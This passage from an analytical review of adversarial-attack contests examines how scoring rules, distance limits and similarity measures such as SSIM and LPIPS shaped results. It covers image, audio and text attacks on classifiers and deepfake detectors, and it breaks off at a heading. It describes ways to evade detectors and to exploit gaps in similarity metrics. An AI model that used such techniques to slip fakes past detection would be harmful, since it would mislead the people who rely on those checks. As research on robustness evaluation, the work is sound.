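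| Audio entry | Team's own detectors | Evasion, participants | Evasion, organisers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation | 0.868 (easier to catch) | 0.614 | 0.562 | 0.430 |
| Selected files | 0.659 (harder to catch) | 0.569 | 0.381 | 0.377 |

The reverberated entry won the audio track. Kim and colleagues conclude that a team's own detectors are not a reliable substitute for the ones it will face. They caution that the two entries differed in more than reverberation, so the comparison does not show why the reverberated one did better. The organisers scored both, and the team designated the reverberated one as its official entry. The paper does not say whether the team chose before seeing the scores. Here the choice didn't affect first place, because the other entry would also have beaten the runner-up's score of 0.346.

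The same thing seems to have happened with text. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a language model that the team trained to evade one surrogate detector. In the contest's evaluation, which the team had not seen, the model's two versions came sixth and seventh, in the middle of the ranking. The team suspects that the model learned to exploit that detector instead of learning to write more like a person.

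Building the detectors last also gave defenders an advantage they would rarely have in practice. They received the finished fakes, unlabelled and mixed with real material, and had a month to study them. Go-To-Germany's image detector first checked each picture against stored fingerprints of the team's own 1,002 fakes. Its audio detector labelled a file fake if its sampling rate, the number of sound measurements per second, differed from that of the reference recordings. This applied to 1,440 of the 11,520 test files, exactly the number three teams would have submitted. It ranked the remaining files by suspicion, then labelled the 960 least suspicious real and the rest fake. A file's label could therefore depend on the other files in the test set, so a website that checks uploads one at a time couldn't use the detector in that form.

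Organisers could prevent most of this by asking entrants to submit detectors as programs, as in 2017, and running them on one file at a time in a standard format. They could also close the detection task before releasing the fakes, while keeping the detectors hidden from the attackers.

### Detectors that call almost everything fake

Many of the 22 image detectors in ImageCLEF were poor at their basic task. The table gives the share of images that four of them labelled correctly. The organisers used two sets of real images and gave the second more weight in the detection score.

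| Detector | Real images, first set | Real images, second set | Organisers' fakes | Participants' fakes | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minbro_01 | 60% | 66% | 80% | 79% | 0.710 |
| gwangseop_lee | 10% | 17% | 90% | 84% | 0.509 |
| kim_minseo | 10% | 17% | 90% | 84% | 0.509 |
| mohamedbasem | 99.9% | 100% | 2% | 6% | 0.505 |

The detection score weights real images and fakes equally, so a program that always answered "fake" or always answered "real" would score 0.5. Sixteen of the 22 detectors scored below 0.6.

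Such detectors make poor targets. If a detector accepts only 10% of genuine photographs, even a perfect imitation would usually fail. At the other extreme, mohamedbasem's detector accepted nearly every fake, so fakes earned credit for evasion whether or not anyone had altered them to fool detectors. Two detectors in the table have nearly the same results in every column, and their owners shared an entry in the generation track. If both counted, one poor detector may in effect have counted twice.

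False alarms, rather than a failure to transfer, may also explain much of the gap between Go-To-Germany's 57.6% evasion rate and the 89–100% in the team's own tests. On average, the 22 detectors correctly labelled 58% of the real images in the first set and 59% in the second. If all the detectors counted equally towards evasion, the team's fakes passed as real almost as often as real images did. This comparison is rough because ImageCLEF does not state which participants' detectors counted or how it averaged their results. Organisers could make it exact by publishing each detector's pass rate for real images alongside the evasion rates.

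A minimum accuracy for target classifiers would help here too. It has to cover both real images and fakes, because mohamedbasem's detector would pass a test on real images alone, and the two detectors that reject almost everything would pass a test on fakes alone. The organisers should make the fakes for this test themselves. If they used the entrants' fakes, they would remove detectors for having been fooled, and a successful attack would lose the targets it had fooled.

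One way to screen the target detectors is to average each one's accuracy on real images and on the organisers' fakes. A detector that always gives the same answer or guesses at random would average 50%. If the two sets of real images count equally, eight of the 22 detectors would reach 60%, including Go-To-Germany's. Requiring 60% on each set separately would leave only four. It would exclude Go-To-Germany's detector, which came second in the detection task, because it recognised just 43% of the first set of real images. The average seems the better rule here because, with only four targets, the remaining scores would depend heavily on each one.

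### Transfer alone or queries as well

The 2018 organisers objected to transfer-only contests because generic examples are easier to resist. They argued that ensemble adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples prepared on several other networks, had already proved effective against transfer in 2017. The results only partly support this. The 2017 baseline that fell to 1.9% against its worst opponent had this kind of training, but attackers could use that same network as a surrogate, so its failure doesn't show that a private network with the same training would do as badly.

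Their stronger argument is that many deployed systems return a decision to anyone who sends an input, so an attacker can adapt to them without knowing how they work. A defence that has faced only generic examples may have survived because it was unusual, and an attacker who can query it can find out how it differs. Full access would be an even harder test. Three of the 2018 organisers already ran a benchmark that gave attacks confidence scores and gradients, but they didn't consider it a realistic security scenario.

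Queries greatly increase the computation a contest needs, however. In 2017, tailoring a separate version of each photograph to each of 105 defences would have raised the total from 780,000 altered images to about 82 million. Under the 2018 limit, each of those could have taken up to 1,000 queries. The 2018 organisers therefore planned to score new entries against only five opponents and to choose the leaders by knockout. The first round used ten images and eliminated half the entries, so an unlucky draw could eliminate a good attack.

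Queries also give defenders new ways to cheat. An attack usually starts from the original picture, so a classifier could store its output for the original and repeat it for every altered version. The 2018 rules required classifiers to treat each image independently and always to give the same output for the same input. The second requirement also affected legitimate defences. The team iyswim, which came second in the 2017 defence track, would have had to make its random resizing and padding repeatable.

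A ban on queries suits a contest about attackers who get one attempt, such as someone uploading a fake to a site that suspends accounts caught doing so. A contest meant to support claims about robustness should allow queries, even if the organisers can then afford only a few target classifiers. Organisers who can pay for both formats should publish a separate ranking for each.

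## Limits on the change to an image, and distance as the score

The simplest rules for keeping an altered image close to its original measure the distance between the two images as lists of numbers. Each list has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

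L∞ and L2 distance can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Raising every value by 1 gives an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 518. Turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ distance of 255 but an L2 distance of 442.

### A fixed limit with clipping

The 2017 organisers limited the L∞ distance to 4, 8, 12 or 16, drawn at random for each batch. Their software enforced the limit by clipping, which means that it moved any value outside the limit to the nearest permitted one. With a limit of 8, it works like this:

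| Original value | Value the attack returned | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 105 |
| 100 | 130 | 108 |
| 100 | 60 | 92 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping brings every stored image within the limit, so the organisers never have to disqualify a team for exceeding it. Nor do they have to decide what to do about an attack that exceeded it by 1 on a single value, perhaps because of a rounding error when saving the file. Clipping also stops teams from cheating by substituting a different image. If a team returns a photograph of a vase in place of a teapot, the defences receive the teapot with a faint imprint of the vase, because no value can end up more than 8 away from the original. Exceeding the limit can lower the team's own score, because a clipped image may no longer fool any classifier.

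Changes smaller than the limit earn no extra credit under this rule, so attackers have good reason to use the whole allowance. TSAIL's winning untargeted attack took ten steps, each moving pixel values by a tenth of the limit. A value that moved in the same direction every time ended up exactly at the limit, and none could go past it. The team's targeted attack used two surrogate networks when the limit was 4 and five when it was 8 or more.

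### Distance as the score

The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge had no limit. The organisers scored attacks by how small a change they needed, and defences by how large a change they forced attackers to make. Write L2(*a*, *d*, *k*) for the distance between image *k* and the version of it that attack *a* made to fool defence *d*. The formulas that Brendel and colleagues give are then:

attack score(*a*) = the median of L2(*a*, *d*, *k*) over all images *k* and the top five defences *d*

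defence score(*d*) = the median over *k* of [ the minimum of L2(*a*, *d*, *k*) over the top five attacks *a* ]

A lower score is better for an attack and worse for a defence. If an attack failed on an image, the organisers entered the distance from the original to a uniform grey image instead.

The minimum inside the defence score makes it a severe test. Suppose two attacks need these distances to fool one defence on three images:

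| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second attack | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Smaller of the two | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The defence scores 1.5, although neither attack has a median below 4. The score corresponds to an attacker who runs every available attack on each image and keeps the best result. The 2017 worst-case score was more lenient in this respect, because it used only the attack that did the most damage across the whole set of images.

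The defence score also penalises ordinary errors. If a defence mislabels an original image, an attack can return that image unchanged, at a distance of zero. A defence that mislabels more than half of the originals would therefore score zero.

Brendel and colleagues chose the median because outliers barely affect it. If an attack needs distances of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40 on five images, its median is 2 but its mean is 9.6, and one image contributes 8 of that. But the median also ignores how badly an attack does on its harder cases. An attack with distances of 1, 1, 1, 30 and 30 beats one that needs 2 every time. Since the attack score pools five defences, an attack could even fail against two of them and still get a good score from the other three.

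The five best scores on the leaderboard of the contest's web page, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, range from 1.600 to 2.293. These distances seem to be based on pixel values from 0 to 1. The images were 64 by 64 pixels, so a distance of 1.6 spread evenly over the image would change each value by 3.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The same change per value in a 299 by 299 image would give a distance of 7.5, so L2 scores from contests with different image sizes aren't directly comparable.

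### Ranking attacks and defences by each other

The two 2018 scores depend on each other, since organisers need the top five defences to rank the attacks and the top five attacks to rank the defences. The rankings can therefore cycle. Suppose some attacks work only on defences that smooth the image, and others only on defences that don't. If smoothing defences hold the top five places, the first kind of attack will lead. Defences without smoothing resist those attacks, so they take the top five places at the next selection. Then the second kind of attack leads, and the smoothing defences return to the top five.

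The organisers dealt with this during the contest by keeping the top five fixed between selections. AIcrowd told entrants that selections would take place every two weeks, but Brendel and colleagues report only two new selections in the fifteen weeks of the contest. They also report that teams could make up to five submissions per track every 24 hours, instead of the one originally proposed. Entrants therefore had much more opportunity than planned to tune their entries to the same five opponents.

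Brendel and colleagues say that the circularity didn't affect the final, because they tested all the attacks on all the defences. That is mostly right, but the final was also a knockout, so only the last ten attacks and the last ten defences were tested against each other on the full set of images.

### A distance score with a fixed penalty

Alibaba ran a contest at IJCAI-19, an AI conference, with product photographs from 110 categories. Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, describe its scoring rule and how they won the targeted track. An attack scored 64 for each classifier it failed to fool on an image. If it succeeded, it scored the average distance between the old and new colours of each pixel:

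*D* = the mean over all pixels of √(Δred² + Δgreen² + Δblue²)

The final score was the mean of these numbers over all images and classifiers, and the lowest score won. A successful attack therefore improved on a failed one by 64 points minus the size of the change. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by more than 64 on this measure, so replacing the image with a different picture would usually have scored worse than a failed attack.

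The penalty also determines how much the success rate must rise to justify a larger change. With a penalty of 64, an attack that succeeds half the time at a distance of 10 scores 37. Increasing the distance to 15 improves the score only if the success rate rises above 55%. If the penalty were 128, the success rate would only have to rise above about 52%.

The formula averages the pixel changes without squaring them first, so it favours changes concentrated in part of the image. Changing a quarter of the pixels by 8 gives the same L2 distance as changing all of them by 4, but Alibaba's measure is only half as large. Wu and colleagues noticed this and confined their targeted changes to a small area of each image. When they converted the results to whole numbers, they also rounded each value towards the original, so a pixel changed from 100 to 103.7 became 103 instead of 104.

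A single score of this kind is hard to interpret. The best result Wu and colleagues report is 34.98. An attack could get that by failing half the time and having an average distance of about 6 when it succeeded, or by failing 40% of the time and having an average distance of about 16 when it succeeded. Organisers who use such a formula should also publish the success rate and the average distance.

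### What attackers do under a distance score

In 2018, a team could improve its score by making smaller changes to images, without fooling any more classifiers. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) describes a targeted entry that starts from a picture the classifier already gives the chosen label and moves it towards the original in small steps, using its 1,000 queries to check that the label stays the same. The basic version reached a median distance of 20.2 from the original. Trying smoother patterns of change reduced this to 15.1, and also using surrogate networks to guide the changes reduced it to 9.5.

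Without a limit, these three versions would all score the same number of hits, since each one starts with a success. With an L2 limit of 10, the last version would succeed in more than half the cases and the other two in fewer than half. With a limit of 25, all three would succeed in more than half.

A distance score is harder to use in a contest without queries. To stop at the smallest change that works, an attacker has to know when the classifier's label changes. Without queries, the attacker has to guess how much to change the image, and a guess that is slightly too low fails. The organisers could instead treat each submitted change as a direction and scale it up or down for each classifier until they found the smallest version that fooled it. The drawback, as in a contest with queries, is that each classifier would then be tested on a different image.

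### How the winner depends on the limit

The success rate of an attack usually rises with the size of the change, and it rises faster for some attacks than for others. Here are two invented attacks under the four limits from 2017:

| Limit | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 15% |
| 8 | 50% | 40% |
| 12 | 55% | 65% |
| 16 | 58% | 80% |
| Average | 50.75% | 50% |

A wins if the limit is 4 or 8, and B wins if it is 12 or 16. If each limit applies to the same number of images, A wins by less than a percentage point. But the 2017 software drew a limit at random for each of 50 batches, so the limits would rarely have been used equally often. If it had drawn limits of 4, 8, 12 and 16 for 11, 12, 13 and 14 batches respectively, B would have won by 52.2% to 51.3%. Organisers can keep chance from deciding the winner by assigning each limit to a quarter of the images.

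A fixed limit compares two attacks' success rates at one distance, while the median distance uses the same information to compare the distances at which they reach a 50% success rate. In the example, A reaches 50% at 8 and B somewhere between 8 and 12, so A would win, even though B is far better at 16.

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, argue that researchers should measure transfer by the whole curve of success rate against distance, because a success rate alone can make a poor surrogate look good. A surrogate that is hard to fool forces the attacker to make large changes, and large changes will fool most weaker classifiers even if they are poorly aimed. In one of their examples, the same attack method fooled a classifier on the same photograph with each of three surrogates. The average change per value was 5.6 with the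 best surrogate, 36 with one picked at random and 88 with the worst, which ruined the picture.

Their score compares the transferred attack with two others on the same target classifier, one with white-box access and one that uses 2,000 queries and sees only labels. It comes down to a ratio of average distances:

transfer score = (query distance − transfer distance) / (query distance − white-box distance)

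A score of 1 means that the transferred attack needs no larger changes than the white-box attack, and 0 means that it does no better than the query attack. These two reference points can be far apart. On one classifier, the white-box attack reached a 50% success rate with an average change of 0.19 per value, while the query attack needed 9.7.

Maho and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet classifiers on 100 images. The best of the three transfer methods scored −0.16 with a random surrogate, so it did worse on average than the query attack. It scored 0.52 with the best surrogate for each image. The test favoured transfer attacks because it assumed the attacker could scale each change to exactly the size needed. The score also uses averages, so a few images that need enormous changes can shift it a lot. The 2018 organisers avoided this problem by using a median.

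The experiments also show that the ranking of real attacks can depend on the limit. The same transfer method was better overall than older white-box methods applied to a surrogate, but the older methods did better on images that needed only a small change. A contest with a very low limit might therefore favour methods that would lose under a higher one. The published tables for 2017 combine all four limits, so they don't show whether this happened that year. Organisers who use several limits already have the separate results and could easily publish them.

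### Distance and what people see

The main objection to L∞ and L2 limits is that they are poor measures of what people notice. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, but every value changes by 255, so both distances are as large as they can be. Ordinary photographs have softer edges, but even a slight shift or rotation will change some values by far more than 16 where a dark object meets a light background. An L∞ limit of 16 therefore excludes many changes that nobody would notice or mind, though a real attacker is free to make them.

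A change within a small distance limit can also alter the correct answer. In a very dark photograph, an object might have pixel values around 10 against a background of 2. A limit of 8 would let an attacker erase the object, and a classifier that no longer found it would be right. An L2 limit has the same problem with small objects. In their own experiments on larger images, Brunner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its L2 distance was below 25.89, the distance produced by changing every value by 5% of the full range. That distance is enough to turn a black square of almost 15 by 15 pixels white. If the digits on a distant speed-limit sign are smaller than that, an attacker could turn a 30 into an 80.

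The excluded attacks were probably the more serious problem for the 2017 contest. A change of at most 16 will rarely turn an ordinary photograph of a teapot into one of something else, but a defence can do well by learning to resist only the kind of change that the rules permit. Kurakin and colleagues warn that networks trained against attacks within an L∞ limit may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to the background, even if people can easily recognise the object.

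Making distance the score doesn't solve this, because attackers then look for the change with the smallest L2 distance, which may not be the least visible one. Brendel and colleagues show, for each of three photographs, the smallest change found by any of the five best untargeted attacks. Against the leading defences, the changes to the photographs of a lighthouse and a bus were clearly visible, though not enough to mislead a person, while the change to the photograph of a parking meter was hard to see.

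The best argument for a crude limit is that anyone can subtract one image from another, find the largest difference and get the same answer. Teams can check their images before they submit them, and organisers can enforce the limit automatically. Checking the 780,000 altered images in the full 2017 workload by eye would take a person more than 1,000 hours, at five seconds each. A losing team can't dispute whether an image was within the limit, even if it objects that L∞ is a bad model of human vision. Similarity measures such as SSIM and LPIPS are meant to follow human judgement more closely, but organisers who adopt one have to defend their choice of formula and the cut-off or weight they give it.

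## Similarity measures inside the score

SSIM and LPIPS express how similar two images look as a single number, so organisers can include visual similarity directly in a score. The two AADD contests did this, and their results show how attackers respond when similarity earns points.

### What SSIM and LPIPS compare

SSIM, the structural similarity index measure, compares two images through a small window that slides over both. In each position it compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark. For a window *x* in the original and the same window *y* in the altered image, the formula is:

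SSIM(*x*, *y*) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the mean of the pixel values, σ² is their variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, keep the formula stable when a window is very dark or flat. The SSIM of the whole image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

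The next table applies the formula to windows of only four pixels.

| Original values | Altered values | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 108, 108, 108, 108 | 0.997 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 108, 92, 108, 92 | 0.48 |
| 60, 60, 140, 140 | 68, 52, 148, 132 | 0.98 |

Every pixel changes by 8 in all three rows, so the L∞ and L2 distances are the same for each. SSIM falls only slightly when a flat patch becomes slightly brighter, but it drops sharply when the same patch becomes speckled. The same speckle on top of a strong pattern barely lowers it. This fits human vision fairly well, since noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass. SSIM still fails on the shifted stripes from the discussion of distance limits, where it is almost −1 for two pictures that look the same.

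Despite its name, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is a distance, so identical images score 0 and less similar images score higher. It passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses instead of the pixels. Suppose two units respond to a patch of the original with 3 and 4, and to the altered patch with 4 and 3. LPIPS first scales each pair to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). It then takes a weighted sum of the squared differences, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look more alike. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, this patch contributes 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.024.

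An LPIPS score depends on the network used to compute it, so the organisers have to name that network in the rules. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested a detector that uses LPIPS to measure how well another program can reconstruct an image. Swapping the network inside LPIPS changed the detector's accuracy by 0.085 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

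### AADD-2025: similarity times hits

The 2025 teams received 1,403 deepfakes, about half of them small, compressed images and the rest larger ones of higher quality. Each time a detector accepted an altered image as real, the attack earned the SSIM between that image and the original:

score(*a*) = Σ SSIM(*I*ₖ, *a*(*I*ₖ)) × [ *d*(*a*(*I*ₖ)) = *real* ]

The sum runs over every image *k* and each of the four detectors *d*, so a perfect attack would have scored 5,612. The formula multiplies similarity and accuracy, although IPLab describes the score as a weighted average of the two. The two released detectors were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121. According to *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025), the two hidden detectors were a vision transformer, which is a different kind of network, and a second DenseNet that used the frequencies in an image instead of its colours.

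MR-CAS won with 2,740 points, followed by Safe AI with 2,709, RoMa with 2,679, GRADIANT with 2,631 and DASH with 2,618. The other eight teams scored between 110 and 2,490. Two perfect hits per image would have earned 2,806 points, so a team could have won by fooling only the released detectors if its changes were faint enough.

The second and third teams came close to doing that. The table combines RoMa's published counts with counts implied by the percentages that *MIG-COW* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports for Safe AI.

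| Team | Score | Mean SSIM | Hits out of 5,612 | Hits on the hidden pair, out of 2,806 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS | 2,740 | 0.74 | about 3,700 | at least 900 or so |
| Safe AI | 2,709 | 0.92 | 2,961 | 157 |
| RoMa | 2,679 | 0.93 | 2,857 | 99 |

The figures for MR-CAS, the winner, are estimates. Battiato and colleagues say that SSIM ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 among the top three teams. The other two teams account for the higher values, so 0.74 should belong to MR-CAS. Dividing its score by 0.74 gives an estimate of its hits, at most 2,806 of which can have come from the released detectors. The same method comes within 0.5% of the true count for the other two teams.

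MR-CAS therefore seems to have fooled the hidden detectors at least five times as often as Safe AI, but with much larger changes, and their scores differed by only about 1%. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning method, which altered the compact internal representation from which an image generator rebuilds the picture, rather than adding noise to the pixels. Battiato and colleagues conclude that such attacks outperform pixel attacks. The hit counts support this conclusion, but the small difference in scores is weak evidence for it. Seo and colleagues found after the contest that their pixel attack would have scored 2,747, enough to win, if they had left out one surrogate. That surrogate had the same design as the hidden transformer but recognised only about 70% of the unaltered fakes. Leaving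 it out would have raised hits on the hidden transformer from 21 to 49.

### When a stronger change pays

Suppose an image has similarity *S* and fools *H* detectors, and a stronger change would give it *S*′ and *H*′. Under a product, the stronger change pays if

*S*′ × *H*′ > *S* × *H*, or equivalently *H*′ / *H* > *S* / *S*′

When similarity drops slightly, the score improves only if the percentage gain in hits exceeds the percentage loss in similarity. For larger drops, the gain has to be somewhat bigger than the loss just to break even, since halving the similarity (a 50% loss) requires twice as many hits (a 100% gain).

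An image with an SSIM of 0.98 that fools three of six detectors earns 2.94 points. If the attacker damages it until its SSIM is 0.60 and it fools all six, it earns 3.60. Fooling all six earns more than the original 2.94 points as long as the SSIM stays above 0.49.

The incentive is strongest for images that fool few detectors. Going from one fooled detector to two raises the score unless the similarity falls by half or more, whereas going from five to six raises it only if the similarity falls by less than a sixth. An image that fools no detectors scores zero however closely it resembles the original, so the attacker may as well keep altering it until it fools one. The only limit is an SSIM of zero, below which fooling a detector would lower the score. Göller and colleagues show one heavily processed image with an SSIM of −0.07.

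Released detectors weaken this incentive, because an attack can fool them with faint changes and earn credit that it could then lose. Pei and colleagues used an older pixel method to prepare images on the ResNet, then tested them on the DenseNet. The last column below adds a hit on the ResNet for every image, assuming that the attack always fooled the network it was built on.

| Largest change per value | Hit rate on the DenseNet | Mean SSIM | Points per image, DenseNet only | Points per image, both |
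|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.863 | 0.045 | 0.908 |
| 8 | 15.4% | 0.788 | 0.121 | 0.909 |
| 16 | 43.4% | 0.603 | 0.262 | 0.865 |

The largest change scores almost six times as high as the smallest when only the DenseNet counts, but it scores lowest when both networks count, even though it transfers eight times as often.

RoMa seems to have misjudged this trade-off. The team made faint changes to the small images and stronger ones to the large images, hoping that the stronger changes would transfer better. The large images averaged 2.06 hits each, under 3% more than the small images' 2.01, but their mean SSIM was 0.87, 13% lower than the small images' mean of almost 1.00. If RoMa had matched that similarity on the large images and kept only its hits on the released detectors, it would have gained about 110 points and won the contest. This is not certain, because the large images might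 have needed stronger changes anyway. Still, the result is another reason to score transfer on the hidden detectors alone.

### AADD-2026: two measures and random compression

In the rules on the University of Catania's *AADD-2026* page, the organisers mention eight trained classifiers, two of which they released, and then say that six would evaluate the images. They probably counted only the six hidden ones.

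The score combined SSIM, LPIPS and hits, with a weight α of 0.5. If the organisers extended the 2025 formula in the obvious way, it was:

score(*a*) = Σ [ α × SSIM + (1 − α) × (1 − LPIPS) ] × [ *d*(*a*(*I*ₖ)) = *real* ]

The way LPIPS enters the formula is an inference. Its scale has to be reversed somehow, because a higher LPIPS means the image looks less like the original. With 1,600 images and six detectors, the maximum score under this formula would be 9,600.

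Each team could enter only one final set of images, so no team could learn from repeated scores. The random processing before scoring included JPEG or JPEG AI compression, which made very faint changes risky because compression may wipe them out. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* that JPEG AI, a newer standard that compresses images with a neural network, leaves traces much like those of image generators. A detector might therefore call an image fake because of the organisers' compression, regardless of how well the attack worked. Luck also affects the scores if two teams' versions of the same picture are processed differently. Organisers can avoid this by choosing the random processing once for each picture and applying it to every team's version.

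Ten of the 21 registered teams appear in the ranking. FakeBusters@UNISA won with 5,561.78 points, and CASALab MSU came second with 4,725.74. Both are listed under the University of Salerno. Mizhi LAb came third with 2,845.52, and the tenth team scored 1,652.26.

The ranking gives totals without methods, but the totals offer some evidence of how the leaders pulled away. If a hit earned at most one point, the winner made at least 5,562 hits, or about 3.5 per image. The two released detectors could have supplied at most 3,200 of those, even if they counted, so the winner must have fooled hidden detectors at least 2,362 times, and CASALab MSU at least 1,526 times. Mizhi LAb's total is low enough to have come from the two released detectors alone, but the team could also have made as many hits as the winner with images only half as similar to the originals. As with Alibaba's score, the total alone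 doesn't show which happened.

### Thresholds, sums and distances

The next table compares the product with three other ways to combine hits with similarity. The visible image has an SSIM of 0.60 and fools all six detectors, and the faint image has an SSIM of 0.98 and fools three. For the three 2025 teams, the threshold applies to each team's mean SSIM. Higher is better except in the last row.

| Rule | Visible image | Faint image | Unaltered image | MR-CAS | Safe AI | RoMa |
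|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM × share of hits | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.483 | 0.477 |
| Share of hits, if SSIM is at least 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Average of SSIM and share of hits | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.722 | 0.721 |
| Distance from a perfect result | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The threshold reverses the order of the two invented images and excludes the 2025 winner. Like a limit on L∞ distance, it gives attackers a reason to use the whole allowance, because an SSIM of 0.90 earns as much as 0.99. It is harder to enforce than an L∞ limit, though. In *ARMOR++*, Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) require their altered images to stay within an L∞ limit and above a minimum SSIM. They enforce the L∞ limit by clipping pixel values, but SSIM has no equivalent of clipping, so their program penalizes any shortfall when it chooses between candidates.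 A contest could reject any image below the threshold, but then an image at 0.899 would lose all the hits it would have kept at 0.901. A gentler rule would gradually blend a failing image with the original until it passed, and then test whether it still fooled any classifier.

The weighted sum is the worst of these for an attack contest. It gives half marks to an unaltered image that fools no classifier, so an attack with a 10% hit rate and an SSIM of 0.88 would score lower than no attack. The ranking also depends on the weights. MR-CAS falls to third when the two parts count equally, and regains first place only if hits carry more than about 57% of the weight.

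The distance rule treats similarity and hit rate as coordinates and measures how far an attack is from scoring 1 on both. An improvement counts for more on whichever measure is further from 1. MR-CAS wins clearly under this rule because the other two teams had high similarity but hit rates far below 1. An unaltered image and a completely different picture that fools every detector are both at a distance of about 1, so the rule doesn't reward leaving an image unaltered.

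Organisers who want to keep the product but give similarity more weight can square the similarity term. The visible image then earns 2.16 points and the faint one 2.88. With this change, both Safe AI and RoMa would have finished ahead of MR-CAS. Organisers can also rescale the measure, as ImageCLEF did with face similarity before multiplying quality by evasion. Raw SSIM gives too much credit, since an image can look badly damaged and still keep 60% of its points.

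For a contest about transfer, the best choice seems to be to set a minimum similarity and count the successful attacks on hidden detectors that meet it. Anyone can then see what the winner achieved, and the organisers have to state how much visible change they will accept. If the score instead multiplies similarity by success, few entrants or readers will work out how it trades one against the other.

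### The same problem with text

The argument for a product is stronger when nobody knows where to put the threshold. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, raise this about text, where there is no counterpart to invisible noise and no obvious limit that suits a short claim as well as a whole news article. Their benchmark, BODEGA, tests attacks on classifiers that look for misinformation, and the InCrediblAE task at CheckThat! 2024 used its score. For each text, the score multiplies three factors:

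BODEGA score = label changed (0 or 1) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

Both similarities run from 0 to 1. A language model trained to compare sentences estimates the similarity of meaning. The character similarity depends on how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker replaces "approaching" with "coming" in the false headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" This takes seven edits in a headline of 67 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 7/67, or 0.90. If the similarity of meaning were 0.95, a successful attack would score 0.85.

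Multiplying two similarities is stricter than averaging them, because a good result on one can't make up for a poor result on the other. For example, an image with an SSIM of 0.96 and an LPIPS of 0.38 would earn 0.79 per hit under the averaged formula suggested for AADD-2026, but only 0.60 if the organisers multiplied SSIM by 1 − LPIPS.

The character factor can miss a change in meaning, as one real attack in the paper shows. A classifier was 95% confident that a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" contained propaganda. After trying 26 rewordings, the attack replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier switched to "no propaganda" with 55% confidence. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a small change in meaning. The edit distance is tiny, giving a similarity of about 0.95, but the new wording presents the hysteria as a reason for what follows instead of an objection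 to it.

### Fooling the measure as well as the classifier

When similarity earns points, attackers optimise it too. RoMa's program for the small images calculated how each pixel affected a combined score of SSIM and success, then adjusted the pixels to raise that score. An attacker using this method can exploit any gap between the similarity formula and human vision without knowing that the gap exists.

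SSIM averages over the whole picture, so it can stay high when one part is badly damaged. If an attack ruins a face that fills a quarter of the image, reducing SSIM there to 0.2, and leaves the background untouched, the overall SSIM is still 0.80. Pei and colleagues report that their changes fell mostly on the main subject and left the background almost unaffected, which they consider a sign of stealth. But people tend to look at the subject, and the evidence for stealth is example pictures, not viewer ratings. Göller and colleagues also tried adding noise to one region of an image, a method they recommend only when concealment doesn't matter. Their example has an SSIM of 0.938, slightly above the average for the faint noise they submitted.

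The choice between SSIM and LPIPS can also determine whether two attacks count as equally visible. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of an attack that fool a detector equally well. Both have an SSIM of about 0.96, but LPIPS is 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other. LPIPS isn't always the better guide. In the same experiments, ordinary JPEG compression had a lower LPIPS than the attacks even though it left significant visible flaws.

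LPIPS has a further weakness because it relies on a neural network, and these attacks are designed to fool neural networks. An attacker who knows which network the organisers use can look for changes that people notice but that barely affect the LPIPS score. Using SSIM as well makes this harder, but only if a poor result on either measure is enough to give the image a low score.

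## Human checks on the altered examples

An alteration can change the correct label, so that the classifier is right to change its answer. No similarity formula can rule out these false hits, which happen easily in text. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, use the claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is false because he only produced it. Adding "not" makes the claim true. An attacker who still labelled it "refuted" would earn credit whenever a fact-checking program correctly judged it true.

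The organisers of the CVPR 2021 ImageNet contest and FEVER 2.0 had people look for false hits.

### The CVPR 2021 contest

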